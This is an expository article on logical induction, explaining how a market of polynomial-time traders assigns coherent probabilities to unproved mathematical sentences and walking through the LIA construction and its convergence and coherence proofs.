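# Logical induction: how a market of bounded traders produces one coherent set of probabilities

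## Why do mathematical sentences need probabilities, and why use a market to set them?

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). The method treats each probability as a price at which imaginary traders with limited computing power can bet on a sentence. The prices count as reasonable if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The subject lies between mathematical logic and the philosophy of probability, which asks, among other things, how strongly a rational person should believe a claim.

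In philosophy, a *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it landed heads.

### A coin and a digit of pi

Suppose a computer runs a program that you know, and you are unsure what it will output. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two reasons this might happen. The output might depend on a coin toss that you did not see. This uncertainty is *empirical*, because you can resolve it only by looking at the coin, after which you can use Bayes' theorem to update your credences. Alternatively, the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and you have not done the calculation. This uncertainty is *logical*, because you could resolve it by calculation alone, without observing anything new.

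People readily assign probabilities to digits of π, even though each digit is fixed. Nobody has the resources to compute the digit in position 10^100, but Yuan (2016) notes in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that most of us would give each of its ten possible values a credence of about one tenth. Number theorists make better-informed guesses of the same kind. Before testing a large number N for divisibility, they can reasonably give it a 1/ln N chance of being prime, or about 1 in 230 when N is near 10^100.

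These credences are also useful. Good (1950) remarked in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* that chess players and applied mathematicians often save time by assuming a theorem simply because it is very likely. For example, they assume that a term of a convergent sequence is close to the limit because the last three terms are close together.

### Why coherence requires certainty about every theorem

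But the ordinary laws of probability rule out a credence of one tenth in a claim about a digit of π. We need a few definitions to see why.

A *theory* is a set of axioms. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the usual theory of the whole numbers, and ZFC is the usual theory of sets. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, and its last sentence is a theorem. "1 + 1 = 2" is a theorem of PA. The correct statement about any particular digit of π is also a theorem of PA, since one could write out the calculation as a proof.

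Credences are *coherent* when they obey the laws of probability across logically related sentences. Writing P(A) for the credence in A, Yuan gives three rules:

- P(A) = 1 if A is trivially true.
- P(A) = P(B) if A and B are equivalent.
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B).

If A is trivially true, the third rule gives P(B) + P(not-B) = 1. If A implies B, then "B and A" is equivalent to A, so applying the third rule to B gives P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not-A). The last term cannot be negative, so P(A) ≤ P(B). This means you must be at least as confident in a consequence as in the statement that implies it.

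This causes a problem in mathematics. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because an implication with a true conclusion is true (and PA proves this one by way of the long calculation). So a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, which means giving φ a credence of 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to not-φ, so φ must have a credence of 0, and a credence of one tenth is ruled out in either case.

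The same argument applies to every theorem, however long its shortest proof, so a perfect Bayesian (someone with coherent credences who revises them by Bayes' theorem) must already be certain of all of them. This is the problem of *logical omniscience*. Good noticed it in 1950 when considering the millionth digit of π. He wrote that, for betting purposes, it is natural to put the probability of a 7 at about 1/10, but he had to reject that judgment under his own theory, as under most others.

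### What coherence leaves open

The argument does not apply to sentences that a theory neither proves nor refutes, which are called *undecidable* in the theory, or independent of it. The standard example for ZFC is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size either as the set of whole numbers or as the set of all real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed that ZFC cannot refute it and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove it, assuming in both cases that ZFC is consistent.

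For PA, an example is the sentence "PA is consistent", which can be written as a claim about numbers by coding proofs as numbers. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA proves its own consistency, then PA also proves a contradiction (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). If everything PA proves is true, then PA is consistent, so it neither proves nor refutes this sentence. Coherence alone therefore allows any credence in it from 0 to 1.

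Garrabrant and colleagues define a *world* as any assignment of true or false to every sentence. Most worlds are absurd, but a reasoner with limited time cannot tell which ones. It starts by using only the logic of "and", "or" and "not" to discard worlds that contradict what has been proved so far. If the only sentence proved is "A implies B", that rules out any world where A is true and B is false, and the other three combinations remain plausible. A *completion* is a consistent way of settling every sentence that a theory leaves open. One completion of PA includes "PA is consistent" and another includes its negation.

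Yuan credits Haim Gaifman with a theorem that connects this picture with coherence. A model of a theory is a mathematical structure in which its axioms are true. Suppose a reasoner gives every axiom a credence of 1. Its credences are coherent if and only if some probability distribution over the models makes its credence in each sentence equal to the probability that the sentence is true in a randomly drawn model. Each model makes every sentence either true or false, so we could equally talk about drawing a completion. A theorem is true in every model, so its credence is 1. An undecidable sentence is true in some models and false in others, so its credence can lie between 0 and 1. If the reasoner later accepts that PA is consistent, it drops the models in which that sentence is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

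But the digits of π are the same in all the models, so someone who learns a digit by calculating it has no models to drop, and coherent credences can't represent what they learned. These credences allow doubt about undecidable sentences but not about provable ones, however hard the proof, which is roughly the reverse of what a working mathematician needs.

### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument for coherence comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti and concerns betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) gives the argument's conclusion as Probabilism, the norm that credences ought to obey the axioms of probability. According to Vineberg's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2016), Ramsey mentioned the danger of a Dutch book only in passing, and philosophers have argued since about what exactly he meant to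 show.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example in which an agent has a credence of 0.51 in a sentence S and 0.51 in not-S. She will therefore pay 51 cents for a bet that pays one dollar if S is true, and 51 cents for a bet that pays one dollar if S is false. If a bookie sells her both, she pays $1.02 and gets back one dollar, because exactly one of the bets pays out. She loses two cents whether or not S is true. If both credences were 0.49, the bookie would instead buy the two bets from her for 98 cents and collect one dollar, so she would again lose two cents. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two credences add up to 1.

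The bookie can choose which side of a bet to take, because the agent both buys and sells at a single price for each sentence. This suits a *sharp* credence, which is a single number. An *imprecise* credence is an interval or a set of probabilities, and someone who has one might decline to bet at prices within that range (whether rationality permits this is a long-running dispute). Good worked with something similar. In one example he put the probability that a certain man has extra-sensory perception between 10^-20 and 10^-3 and declined to be more precise, although he assumed that an exact value existed.

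Suppose the bookie has used a computer to work out the millionth digit of π, and our agent has a credence of 0.10 that it is a 7. At 10 cents, she will buy or sell a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. If it is a 7, the bookie buys the bet from her and she loses 90 cents. If it is not, he sells her the bet and she loses 10 cents. Her loss is certain in both cases, since no consistent world has a different digit. Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this makes the argument implausibly strong. As Garrabrant and colleagues report his point, the bookie only needs to know one logical fact that the agent does not.

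Requiring less logic of the agent doesn't solve the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the axiom about certainty can require a credence of 1 in all necessary truths, in all logical truths, or only in the truths of propositional logic. The weakest version doesn't require certainty about the digits of π, but an agent that knew only propositional logic would have no guidance about them. Even this version is too demanding, because a truth table for a formula with n letters has 2^n rows, so no one could check long formulas this way.

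In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, published in 1967 and reprinted as Hacking (2012), Hacking observes that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, and that this is a waste if the computing costs more than the prize. It is hard to see how a norm of rationality could require that.

### Repairs before 2016

Good had already suggested a fix. One of his axioms gave equivalent sentences equal probabilities, and he replaced it with a version that applies only once you have *seen* that they are equivalent. You then have to be certain of a theorem only once you have its proof. Good added that a set of beliefs found to contain a contradiction "is now unreasonable", whereas under the old axiom it would have been unreasonable all along. Hacking also proposed relaxing the rules until you have a proof, and called for a weaker Dutch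 book test.

This removes the absurd demand but constrains credences very little. Good's weakened axiom lets you have a credence of 0.9 that the millionth digit is a 7 before you have calculated it. Leonard Savage in 1967, and most people since, also wanted credences to match the rate at which similar claims are true when there is no better information. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise complain that the relaxed rules leave open how to set a probability while a logical connection is suspected but unproved.

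Another line of work described the ideal state that a reasoner might approach given unlimited time. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined one such probability distribution over sentences in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computable process can approximate it. They also proved more generally that no computable process can approach a state that is coherent, even in a weak sense, and also has two other desirable features. The first is that the reasoner avoids extreme credences in sentences that lack a proof or disproof. The second is that its credence in "every number has property F" approaches 1 as it checks more numbers and finds no exception. Any proposal therefore has to give something up, and logical induction gives up the second feature.

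### The 2016 proposal

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the betting but limited the bookies' computing power. On each of an endless series of days, a reasoner posts a price from 0 to 1 for every sentence, and will buy or sell at that price a share worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price is the reasoner's credence. Each day, a *deductive process* also releases a finite list of proved sentences, which grows over time; on day n it might contain every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. The bookies are traders, programs that run in polynomial time, meaning that the time they take on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The paper calls a market a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a finite amount. Its main theorem is that for every deductive process, some algorithm computes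 a logical inductor.

Under this restriction, the mistakes that matter are those that follow a simple pattern. A trader who happens to know one digit of π can still win 90 cents from the reasoner, but only once, which does no harm. Suppose instead that the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 0.30 for each new digit, while sevens continued to turn up a tenth of the time. A very short program could sell one share per digit and gain an average of 20 cents each time, without end and without knowing any digit in advance. To pass the test, the prices have to move towards one tenth, assuming there is no quick way to predict the digits. This answers Savage's demand, which Good's axiom could not do. It is also the main reason for using a market, because anyone who can spot a regularity with little computation can profit from it until the price takes it into account.

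"Logical Induction" acknowledges earlier work on the idea. Scott Aaronson had argued that an account of logical uncertainty must take computational complexity seriously, and Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock had used betting markets as learning algorithms in 2012. "Logical Induction" added a market in every sentence of a formal language and derived many results from a single criterion. It lists seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner about mathematics. Its algorithm was designed to have only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, but the paper proves formal versions of ten more and offers this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning. This is decent evidence, though the criterion's polynomial-time limit on traders was chosen for convenience, and a stricter limit would give cruder prices that take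 less time to compute.

"Logical Induction" describes its algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and cannot choose which questions to think about. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is.

Ten years later the theory still has roughly that standing. In a September 2026 survey inviting mathematicians to work on problems in AI safety, Levine discusses logical induction in connection with programs that read each other's source code. Such a program may need some degree of confidence about what another will do before it can find a proof. Levine writes that logical induction "provides one answer" to how the program should assign something like probabilities to unproved statements.

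## How are the prices computed from the traders' bets?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm, LIA, has three parts. MarketMaker takes a single trader and finds prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. TradingFirm combines all the polynomial-time traders into one, since MarketMaker works on only one trader. Budgeter limits what each trader can lose, because otherwise one trader's losses could offset another's winnings in the combined trader.

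### What a trader submits

Each day, a trader submits a formula for each of finitely many sentences, rather than a fixed order such as "buy three shares of φ". The formula turns the prices up to and including today's into a number of shares to buy, or to sell if the number is negative. For example, the formula 2(0.8 − p) buys 0.6 shares of φ if today's price p is 0.50 and sells 0.2 shares if it is 0.90. Traders build these formulas from prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values, and dividing by a number that is at least 1. These operations are all continuous, so the size of an order never jumps when a price moves slightly.

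Since a share of φ pays a dollar only if φ is true, the same trade can gain in one world and lose in another. A trader's net worth in a world is the sum of its gains and losses there so far. This is a *plausible net worth* if the sentences proved so far have not ruled that world out. A trader *exploits* the market if its plausible net worths, taken over all days and all worlds not yet ruled out on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

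Computing the prices is difficult because they depend on the traders' orders, which in turn depend on the prices. For example, a trader might buy one share of φ whenever it costs less than 50 cents and sell one share otherwise, so no price makes it stay out of the market. This matters most for a sentence that refers to its own price, such as "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share pays a dollar, but otherwise it is false and a share pays nothing. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore make money at every price.

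Continuity rules this trader out. If a trader with a continuous formula buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest thinking of a trader as someone who can read the prices only to a finite precision.

### Two traders and one sentence

Suppose only two traders deal in φ. At price p, trader 1 demands 2(0.8 − p) shares and trader 2 demands 1(0.3 − p) shares. Trader 1 buys whenever φ costs less than 80 cents, and trader 2 sells whenever it costs more than 30 cents. Their combined demand is

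2(0.8 − p) + (0.3 − p) = 1.9 − 3p,

which is zero when p is 1.9/3, or about 0.633. At that price trader 1 buys a third of a share and trader 2 sells a third of a share. The price is an average of 0.8 and 0.3 in which 0.8 counts double, because trader 1's order responds twice as strongly to the price.

If φ is true, trader 1 gains about 12 cents and trader 2 loses the same amount. If φ is false, trader 1 loses about 21 cents and trader 2 gains that amount. The reasoner who posted the price breaks even in both cases, although it doesn't know whether φ is true.

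If the market has only one sentence and traders' demand for it is linear in its price, simple algebra gives the price. In general, though, a trader's order for one sentence can depend on the price of another, so MarketMaker has to find all the prices at once. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a strategy that buys whichever of φ and not-not-φ is cheaper and sells the other.

### MarketMaker

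MarketMaker receives one trader's formulas for day n, together with all the earlier prices. If the trader deals in k sentences, a list of prices for them is a point in a k-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. The proof uses a map that takes each such point to another point in the cube:

new price of φ = old price of φ + shares of φ demanded at the old prices, cut off at 0 and 1.

The price goes up if the trader would buy and down if it would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but they say it works.

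The map is continuous because the formulas are continuous. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. In one dimension, the map cannot lower a price of 0 or raise a price of 1, so by continuity it must leave some price from 0 to 1 unchanged.

At a fixed point, adding the demand for φ and cutting off the result has no effect on the price. This can happen in three ways:

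- The trader demands no shares of φ.
- It buys, and the price is already 1.
- It sells, and the price is already 0.

None of these can make money, because a share is always worth between zero and one dollar, and the trader buys only at one dollar and sells only at zero. For instance, a trader that orders one share of φ whatever the price gets it for a dollar. The trader's gain for the day, summed over all the sentences, is therefore zero or less in every world. This includes the absurd worlds, so MarketMaker never needs to check the list of proved sentences.

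Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't provide a method for finding it. Applying the map repeatedly may not reach it. In the toy market, the map takes p to 1.9 − 2p, so a price that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.9, then to 0.1, and then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The fixed point might also have irrational coordinates, which can't be written exactly with a finite number of digits.

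MarketMaker avoids both problems by searching for approximate prices. It tries every list of rational prices in turn until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2^-n dollars in any world. Each test is a finite calculation, because the gain depends only on the truth values of the k sentences (at most 2^k combinations) and the formulas give exact rational results at rational prices. The search always ends because the trader's largest possible gain varies continuously with the prices and is at most zero at the fixed point. That maximum therefore stays below 2^-n at all prices close enough to that point, and some of those prices are rational. Sentences the trader does not deal in get a price of 0 for the day.

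Treating the two toy traders as one shows how the concession works. On day 7 the tolerance is 1/128 of a dollar, or about 0.78 cents. At a price of 0.63 the traders together demand 0.01 shares and gain at most 0.37 cents, so MarketMaker would accept this price. At 0.64 they sell 0.02 shares and gain 1.28 cents if φ is false, so MarketMaker would reject it. By day 10 the tolerance is below a tenth of a cent, and MarketMaker would reject 0.63 but accept 0.633.

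The trader can gain at most 1/2 dollar on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on, so its total gain always stays below one dollar. Its net worth is therefore bounded above in every world, and it cannot exploit the market even if its losses grow without limit.

### Budgeter

MarketMaker can prevent any one trader from exploiting the market, but the criterion covers infinitely many traders. Giving MarketMaker the sum of their orders isn't enough, because that limits only their combined winnings. If one trader wins a dollar every day while another loses a dollar every day, their combined winnings stay the same, even though the first trader is exploiting the market.

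Budgeter deals with this by giving a trader a fixed budget of b dollars. Take a world W that is plausible on day n. Let M be the money the trader has left in W, meaning b plus its net worth in W up to the day before. Let L be the amount that today's order would lose in W. Budgeter multiplies the whole order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

1 / max(1, L/M).

If the trader can afford the order in every plausible world, L never exceeds M, so the factor is 1 and the order goes through unchanged. Otherwise, Budgeter shrinks the order until the trader can just cover it in the worst case. If the trader's net worth was −b or less on some earlier day, in a world that was plausible that day, Budgeter cancels the order.

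For example, suppose a trader has a budget of $5 and has lost $3 in its worst plausible world. It now submits an order that could lose another $4 there. Budgeter halves the order, so the trader can lose at most its remaining $2. However, Budgeter records the order as if it had gone through in full, which puts the trader's loss in that world at $7, more than its budget. Budgeter therefore cancels everything the trader submits from the next day on, even if a later proof shows that this world was impossible.

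Too small a budget can stop a trader that was right all along, but every exploiting trader still exploits the market with some whole-number budget. By definition, an exploiting trader's plausible net worth never falls below some fixed level. Suppose it never falls as low as −$40. With a budget of $40, Budgeter never changes the trader's orders, so the budgeted copy makes exactly the same trades as the original. We don't know in advance which budget is large enough, so the construction has to include every whole-number budget.

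L depends on today's prices, which MarketMaker has not yet set. But the scaling factor uses only the operations that traders may use, so Budgeter's output is another continuous formula, and MarketMaker can treat it like any other.

Budgeter is also the only part of the algorithm that uses the deductive process directly, so proofs change the price by changing which traders can still afford to trade. Suppose a trader with a budget of $5 buys one share of φ a day while the price stays at 50 cents. As long as worlds where φ is false remain plausible, the trader loses 50 cents a day in those worlds, and after ten days it can no longer trade. But if a proof of φ appears on day 8, those worlds are ruled out. The trader is ahead in every remaining world and can go on buying indefinitely. A trader selling φ at the same price loses 50 cents a day in every remaining world and eventually runs out of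 money, however large its budget.

### TradingFirm

TradingFirm needs a list of all polynomial-time traders. Garrabrant and colleagues build it with the standard trick of pairing every program with every polynomial, because no program can decide in general whether another runs in polynomial time. For each pair, the algorithm runs the program on day n for at most the number of steps that the polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid set of formulas in that time, those are its order, and otherwise it makes no trade that day. Every entry on this list runs in polynomial time, and every polynomial-time trader appears at least once, paired with a polynomial that gives it enough time.

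The kth trader on the list starts trading on day k. TradingFirm makes a copy of it for each budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, passes each copy through Budgeter, and multiplies the resulting order by a weight of 2^(−k−b). The firm's order is the sum of all these weighted orders. For example, the fifth trader's copy with a $3 budget has a weight of 2^(−8), or 1/256.

The sum covers infinitely many budgets, but it can be reduced to finitely many terms. Only the first n traders are active on day n, and the algorithm can calculate a bound on how much any of them could have lost so far at any prices. For budgets above this bound, Budgeter leaves a trader's orders unchanged, so all copies of the trader with those budgets place the same order and their weights can be added together in a single term.

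The weights also keep the firm's losses finite. A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, so the firm can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b. The weights 2^(−k) add to 1, and the sum 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + ... is 2, so the firm never loses more than $2 in any plausible world.

Now suppose some polynomial-time trader exploits the market. It is number k on the list for some k. Starting it on day k costs it only its first few trades, which change its net worth by a limited amount, so it still exploits the market. So does its copy for some budget b. The firm receives 2^(−k−b) of whatever this copy makes and loses at most $2 on all the others:

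firm's net worth ≥ 2^(−k−b) × copy's net worth − 2.

A fixed fraction of an unbounded amount is still unbounded. The firm's net worth therefore has no upper bound, and it never falls below −$2, so the firm exploits the market too.

### Why no trader exploits the result

The full algorithm starts with an empty price history on day 1. On each day n, it runs TradingFirm, which uses the prices from the first n − 1 days to produce the firm's formulas. It then runs MarketMaker, which uses these formulas and the same price history to compute the prices for day n. The algorithm adds these prices to the history before the next day.

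If any polynomial-time trader exploited these prices, the firm would exploit them too. But MarketMaker sets the prices so that the firm's total gain stays below one dollar in every world, which means the firm doesn't exploit them. So no polynomial-time trader does either, and LIA is a logical inductor. The proof doesn't depend on which sentences the deductive process releases, or how quickly, so the same construction works for any deductive process.

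The two bounds also limit how much a particular trader can win. The firm's net worth is below $1, so by the inequality above, each copy wins less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader on the list with a budget of $5, that limit is $98,304. For the thousandth trader with a budget of $1, it is more than 10^301 dollars. Actual winnings may be far smaller. But the theorem would hold even if a sensible strategy with a high number on the list kept beating the market for an extremely long time, which is one reason we can learn so little from the existence proof about the prices on any given day.

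### Which choices are arbitrary

The order of the traders on the list affects the prices, although the proof never uses it. In the toy market, if both traders are within their budgets, the first trader on the list has a total weight of 1/2 across its copies and the second has 1/4. If the trader who demands 2(0.8 − p) comes first, the combined demand is 0.875 − 1.25p and the price is 0.70. If the other trader comes first, the combined demand is 0.55 − p and the price is 0.55, even though neither trader has changed its strategy or learned anything about φ.

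The weights are just as arbitrary. The proof requires each copy to have a positive weight, the firm's possible losses to be finite, and the firm's order to be computable. Many other weighting schemes meet these conditions. Similarly, any computable series of positive tolerances with a finite sum could replace 2^-n.

The prices also depend on the order in which MarketMaker searches, particularly early on. With the original unweighted demands, the 50-cent tolerance on day 1 allows a price of 1/2, where the traders gain at most 20 cents, and also a price of 2/3, where they gain at most about 7 cents. MarketMaker uses the first allowed price it tries.

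A smaller tolerance does not always remove this freedom, because there may be several exact fixed points. Suppose one trader buys φ only below 40 cents and another sells it only above 60 cents. Nobody trades between those prices, so every price from 0.40 to 0.60 is a fixed point. The order in which the algorithm searches through the fractions determines the single price it posts. Whether choices like these still affect a sentence's price in the long run depends on whether the theory proves or disproves the sentence.

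### What it costs to run

Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time of logical inductors "abysmal". They give no formula for LIA's running time because it depends on how one lists the traders and the rational numbers. For example, 20 sentences priced in whole cents have 101^20 (about 10^40) possible price lists, and MarketMaker may have to check each list in up to 2^20 (about a million) worlds. Whole cents also soon become too coarse, because the tolerance halves every day.

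The other two subroutines add to the computation. Budgeter checks every combination of truth values for the sentences a trader has ever traded, to find which combinations agree with the proofs so far. TradingFirm adds a new trader every day, and the polynomial that limits that trader's running time can be arbitrarily large.

The algorithm can still run on very small problems. *Logical induction in Python*, a software package that favours simplicity over efficiency, includes an example about the colour of the sky. After the first update, the price of "the sky is blue" is 1 and the price of "the sky is blue or the sky is green" is 0. These prices are incoherent, since the first sentence implies the second, but they are consistent with the logical induction criterion, which allows any prices on any finite number of days.

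A method that needs less computation might meet the same criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose their definitions for clarity rather than speed, and they leave open how much running time a logical inductor needs to reach good prices sooner.

### A market that moves after the trader

A market has a large advantage if it computes a trader's order before setting a price. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) shows how large this advantage can be in a simple model with one asset, whose price rises or falls by a fixed percentage in each period. The trader is a program that takes the price history and returns the number of shares to hold or sell short until the next price appears. Svozil proves that for every such program that always returns an exact rational number, there is a computable sequence of prices on which its total gain is never positive,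 and is negative from the first time it takes a position.

To construct the sequence, one runs the trader's program at each step and moves the price against the trader. The price falls if the trader holds shares, rises if it has sold short, and alternately rises and falls if it holds nothing. In Svozil's example, a trader holds one share, then sells one share short, and then stays out. With a starting price of 100 and moves of 10 per cent, the prices are 100, 90, 99 and 108.9. The trader loses 10 in the first period and 9 in the second.

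Svozil presents this as a restatement of a familiar argument, not a new impossibility result. The same argument shows that no program can predict every computable sequence of bits, because one can always make the next bit the opposite of the program's prediction.

MarketMaker also computes the trader's order before setting the price, but it cannot use this to guarantee that the trader loses, as Svozil's market can. In Svozil's model, the trader's profit depends on the next price, which the market chooses. A share of φ pays out according to whether φ is true, which prices cannot change. MarketMaker can only offer a price at which the trader has no order worth placing, which limits the trader's gain to 2^-n.

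But MarketMaker's guarantee covers far more traders. Svozil's price sequence is designed to defeat one program, and a different program needs a different sequence. No single sequence could make every trader lose, because a trader who always holds a share and a trader who is always short cannot both lose on the same price move. A logical inductor is a single price sequence that must work against every polynomial-time trader. This is possible because the criterion lets traders win as long as their winnings are bounded, and because TradingFirm combines them all into one trader.

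The timing differs too. Svozil's trader commits before the next price exists, so the market can respond to it, whereas a trader in logical induction reacts to the price that MarketMaker is still choosing. Svozil considers a similar case, in which the trader always matches the direction of the current price move and the market always moves against the trader's current position. These rules contradict each other, and if each program simulates the other before acting, neither finishes. Continuous orders avoid the contradiction because the trader can shrink its order smoothly to zero.

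Another way to avoid paradox is to answer at random in the cases that would cause it. A *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that programs can consult about one another's behaviour, can do this. According to *bounded oracle induction*, which rebuilds logical induction from a limited version of this device, reflective oracles rely on Kakutani's fixed point theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's.

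Svozil also proves a converse: if a known program generates the prices and the price changes in every period, then some trader profits in every period by running the program to learn the next price. The same idea works against the logical inductor LIA, which is also a program. A trader with enough time can run LIA in advance and learn the exact price it will give on day n to the sentence "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". The trader buys if that price is below 50 cents and sells otherwise, making at least 50 cents either way. If it waits for each sentence to be proved or refuted before betting on the next, it never risks more than a dollar, and its winnings grow without limit.

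This does not contradict the existence theorem, because such a trader takes longer than polynomial time and so is not on TradingFirm's list. But the argument applies to any computable market over a theory, such as PA, that can describe the market's own program. Each such market can be exploited by some computable trader, so the list has to exclude some computable traders, although polynomial time may be just a convenient cutoff.

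## Why do the prices settle, and why on coherent probabilities?

In every logical inductor, the price of each sentence converges, and the limiting prices are coherent. Both facts follow from the criterion alone, so they don't depend on how LIA computes its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove these and most of their other results by supposing that the prices lack the property, then describing a polynomial-time trader who would exploit those prices.

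### Why each price converges

Suppose the price of a sentence φ never converges. Since the price stays between 0 and 1, there must be a rational number p and a positive rational number ε such that it falls below p − ε infinitely often and rises above p + ε infinitely often. For example, if p is 0.50 and ε is 0.10, the price keeps dropping below 40 cents and climbing above 60 cents.

A trader could buy a share whenever the price is below 40 cents, sell it once the price is above 60 cents, and repeat, earning at least 20 cents each round. It doesn't have to predict when the price will swing, because its orders respond to each day's price. The two levels are written into its program, so it doesn't have to find them either. The criterion rules out exploitation by every polynomial-time trader, including any whose program contains the right levels.

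This simple trader needs two repairs. First, orders must vary continuously with prices, but this trader's order jumps from nothing to a full share as the price crosses 40 cents. The repaired trader starts buying when the price falls to p − ε/2, or 45 cents, and increases its order steadily until the price reaches 40 cents. Likewise, it starts selling at 55 cents and sells everything at 60 cents.

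The other problem is risk. If the price stayed low for 1,000 days, the trader might buy 1,000 shares at nearly 40 cents each and stand to lose almost $400 if φ is false. If each low spell were longer than the last, its possible losses would have no limit, and it would not count as exploiting the market even if it made a profit every time it sold. The repaired trader therefore never holds more than one share. If it holds H shares at the start of the day, its order is

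(1 − H) × buying signal − H × selling signal,

where each signal is a number from 0 to 1. The buying signal is 0 at 45 cents, 0.5 at 42.5 cents, and 1 at 40 cents or below. Here is one full round:

| Price | Order | Shares held afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 44 cents | buys 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 42.5 cents | buys 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 38 cents | buys 0.4 | 1 |
| 57 cents | sells 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 63 cents | sells 0.6 | 0 |

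The trader pays 41 cents and receives 60.6 cents, so it gains 19.6 cents.

In general, it buys at prices at least ε/2 below p and sells at prices at least ε/2 above p. If V is the total number of shares it has bought and sold so far, its cash is at least

(ε/2) × V − p × H.

Since H is never more than 1, the trader's cash never falls below −p, and its shares can't be worth less than zero. Every full swing in the price takes its holdings from one share to none and back, so V grows without limit. The trader's net worth therefore tends to infinity in every world, although the trader never risks more than p dollars. The trader can write out its formula for day n in polynomial time, because the formula is n copies of the same few lines. No such trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price of φ must converge.

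The trader makes money from the movement of the price, whether φ is true or false. This argument therefore doesn't use proofs, and the result covers undecidable sentences as well as theorems.

### Why the limiting prices are coherent

Convergence alone would allow a theorem's price to settle at 0.7. To rule this out, Garrabrant and colleagues use Gaifman's work of 1964, which reduces coherence to three conditions on the limiting prices:

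- If the theory proves φ, the limiting price of φ is 1.
- If the theory refutes φ, the limiting price of φ is 0.
- If the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limiting prices.

Prices can violate these conditions in four ways, and a different trader profits from each. In the last two rows of this table, φ and ψ are sentences that the theory proves are not both true.

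| Violation | What the trader does every day |
|---|---|
| A theorem φ settles below 1 | buys one share of φ |
| A refutable φ settles above 0 | sells one share of φ |
| "φ or ψ" settles below the sum | buys "φ or ψ", sells φ and sells ψ |
| "φ or ψ" settles above the sum | sells "φ or ψ", buys φ and buys ψ |

Suppose φ and ψ can't both be true, and their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents while "φ or ψ" settles at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 70 cents and buy one share of "φ or ψ" for 60 cents, which leaves it with 10 cents. If φ or ψ is true, it owes a dollar on that share and collects a dollar on "φ or ψ". If both are false, none of the shares pays anything. The trader keeps the 10 cents in every case and can make the same trade the next day.

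The trader starts trading on some day s, when the prices are close enough to their limits that the violation stays larger than some fixed ε. By then, the deductive process must also have released enough theorems to establish the relevant fact using only "and", "or" and "not", which rules out every world in which the trade loses money. From then on, the trader gains at least ε a day in every plausible world. The proof needs convergence because otherwise the violation might disappear whenever the trader acted on it. The day s is written into the trader's program, and again nobody has to know what it is.

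The limiting prices therefore define a probability measure over the worlds consistent with the theory. If the theory includes the axioms of first-order logic, these worlds are its completions, and the limiting price of φ is the probability that a randomly drawn completion includes φ. For example, the limiting price of "PA is consistent" is the total probability of the completions of PA that include this sentence.

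Abram Demski had already described a computable method with coherent limits in 2012, before logical induction. Assigning theorems a probability of 1 in the limit is even easier. A reasoner could price every sentence at 0 and raise the price to 1 when a proof appears, although its limits would still be incoherent because an undecidable sentence and its negation would both stay at 0. This reasoner's prices would reflect only what the deductive process had already proved. The main advantage of logical induction is that its prices can be good long before a proof appears.

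### What the prices get right before a proof arrives

Suppose a program takes a number n and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory can't prove this for all n at once. For each particular n, the theory can prove the sentence "the program's output on n is 0, 1 or 2" by working through the whole computation. The proof may take an enormous number of steps, although the sentence is short and easy to write down.

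Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem for such cases, called *provability induction*. If a polynomial-time program can list a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1. This holds however long the proofs are. Even if the proof of φₙ appears only on day 10ⁿ, the price of φₙ is close to 1 on day n once n is large enough.

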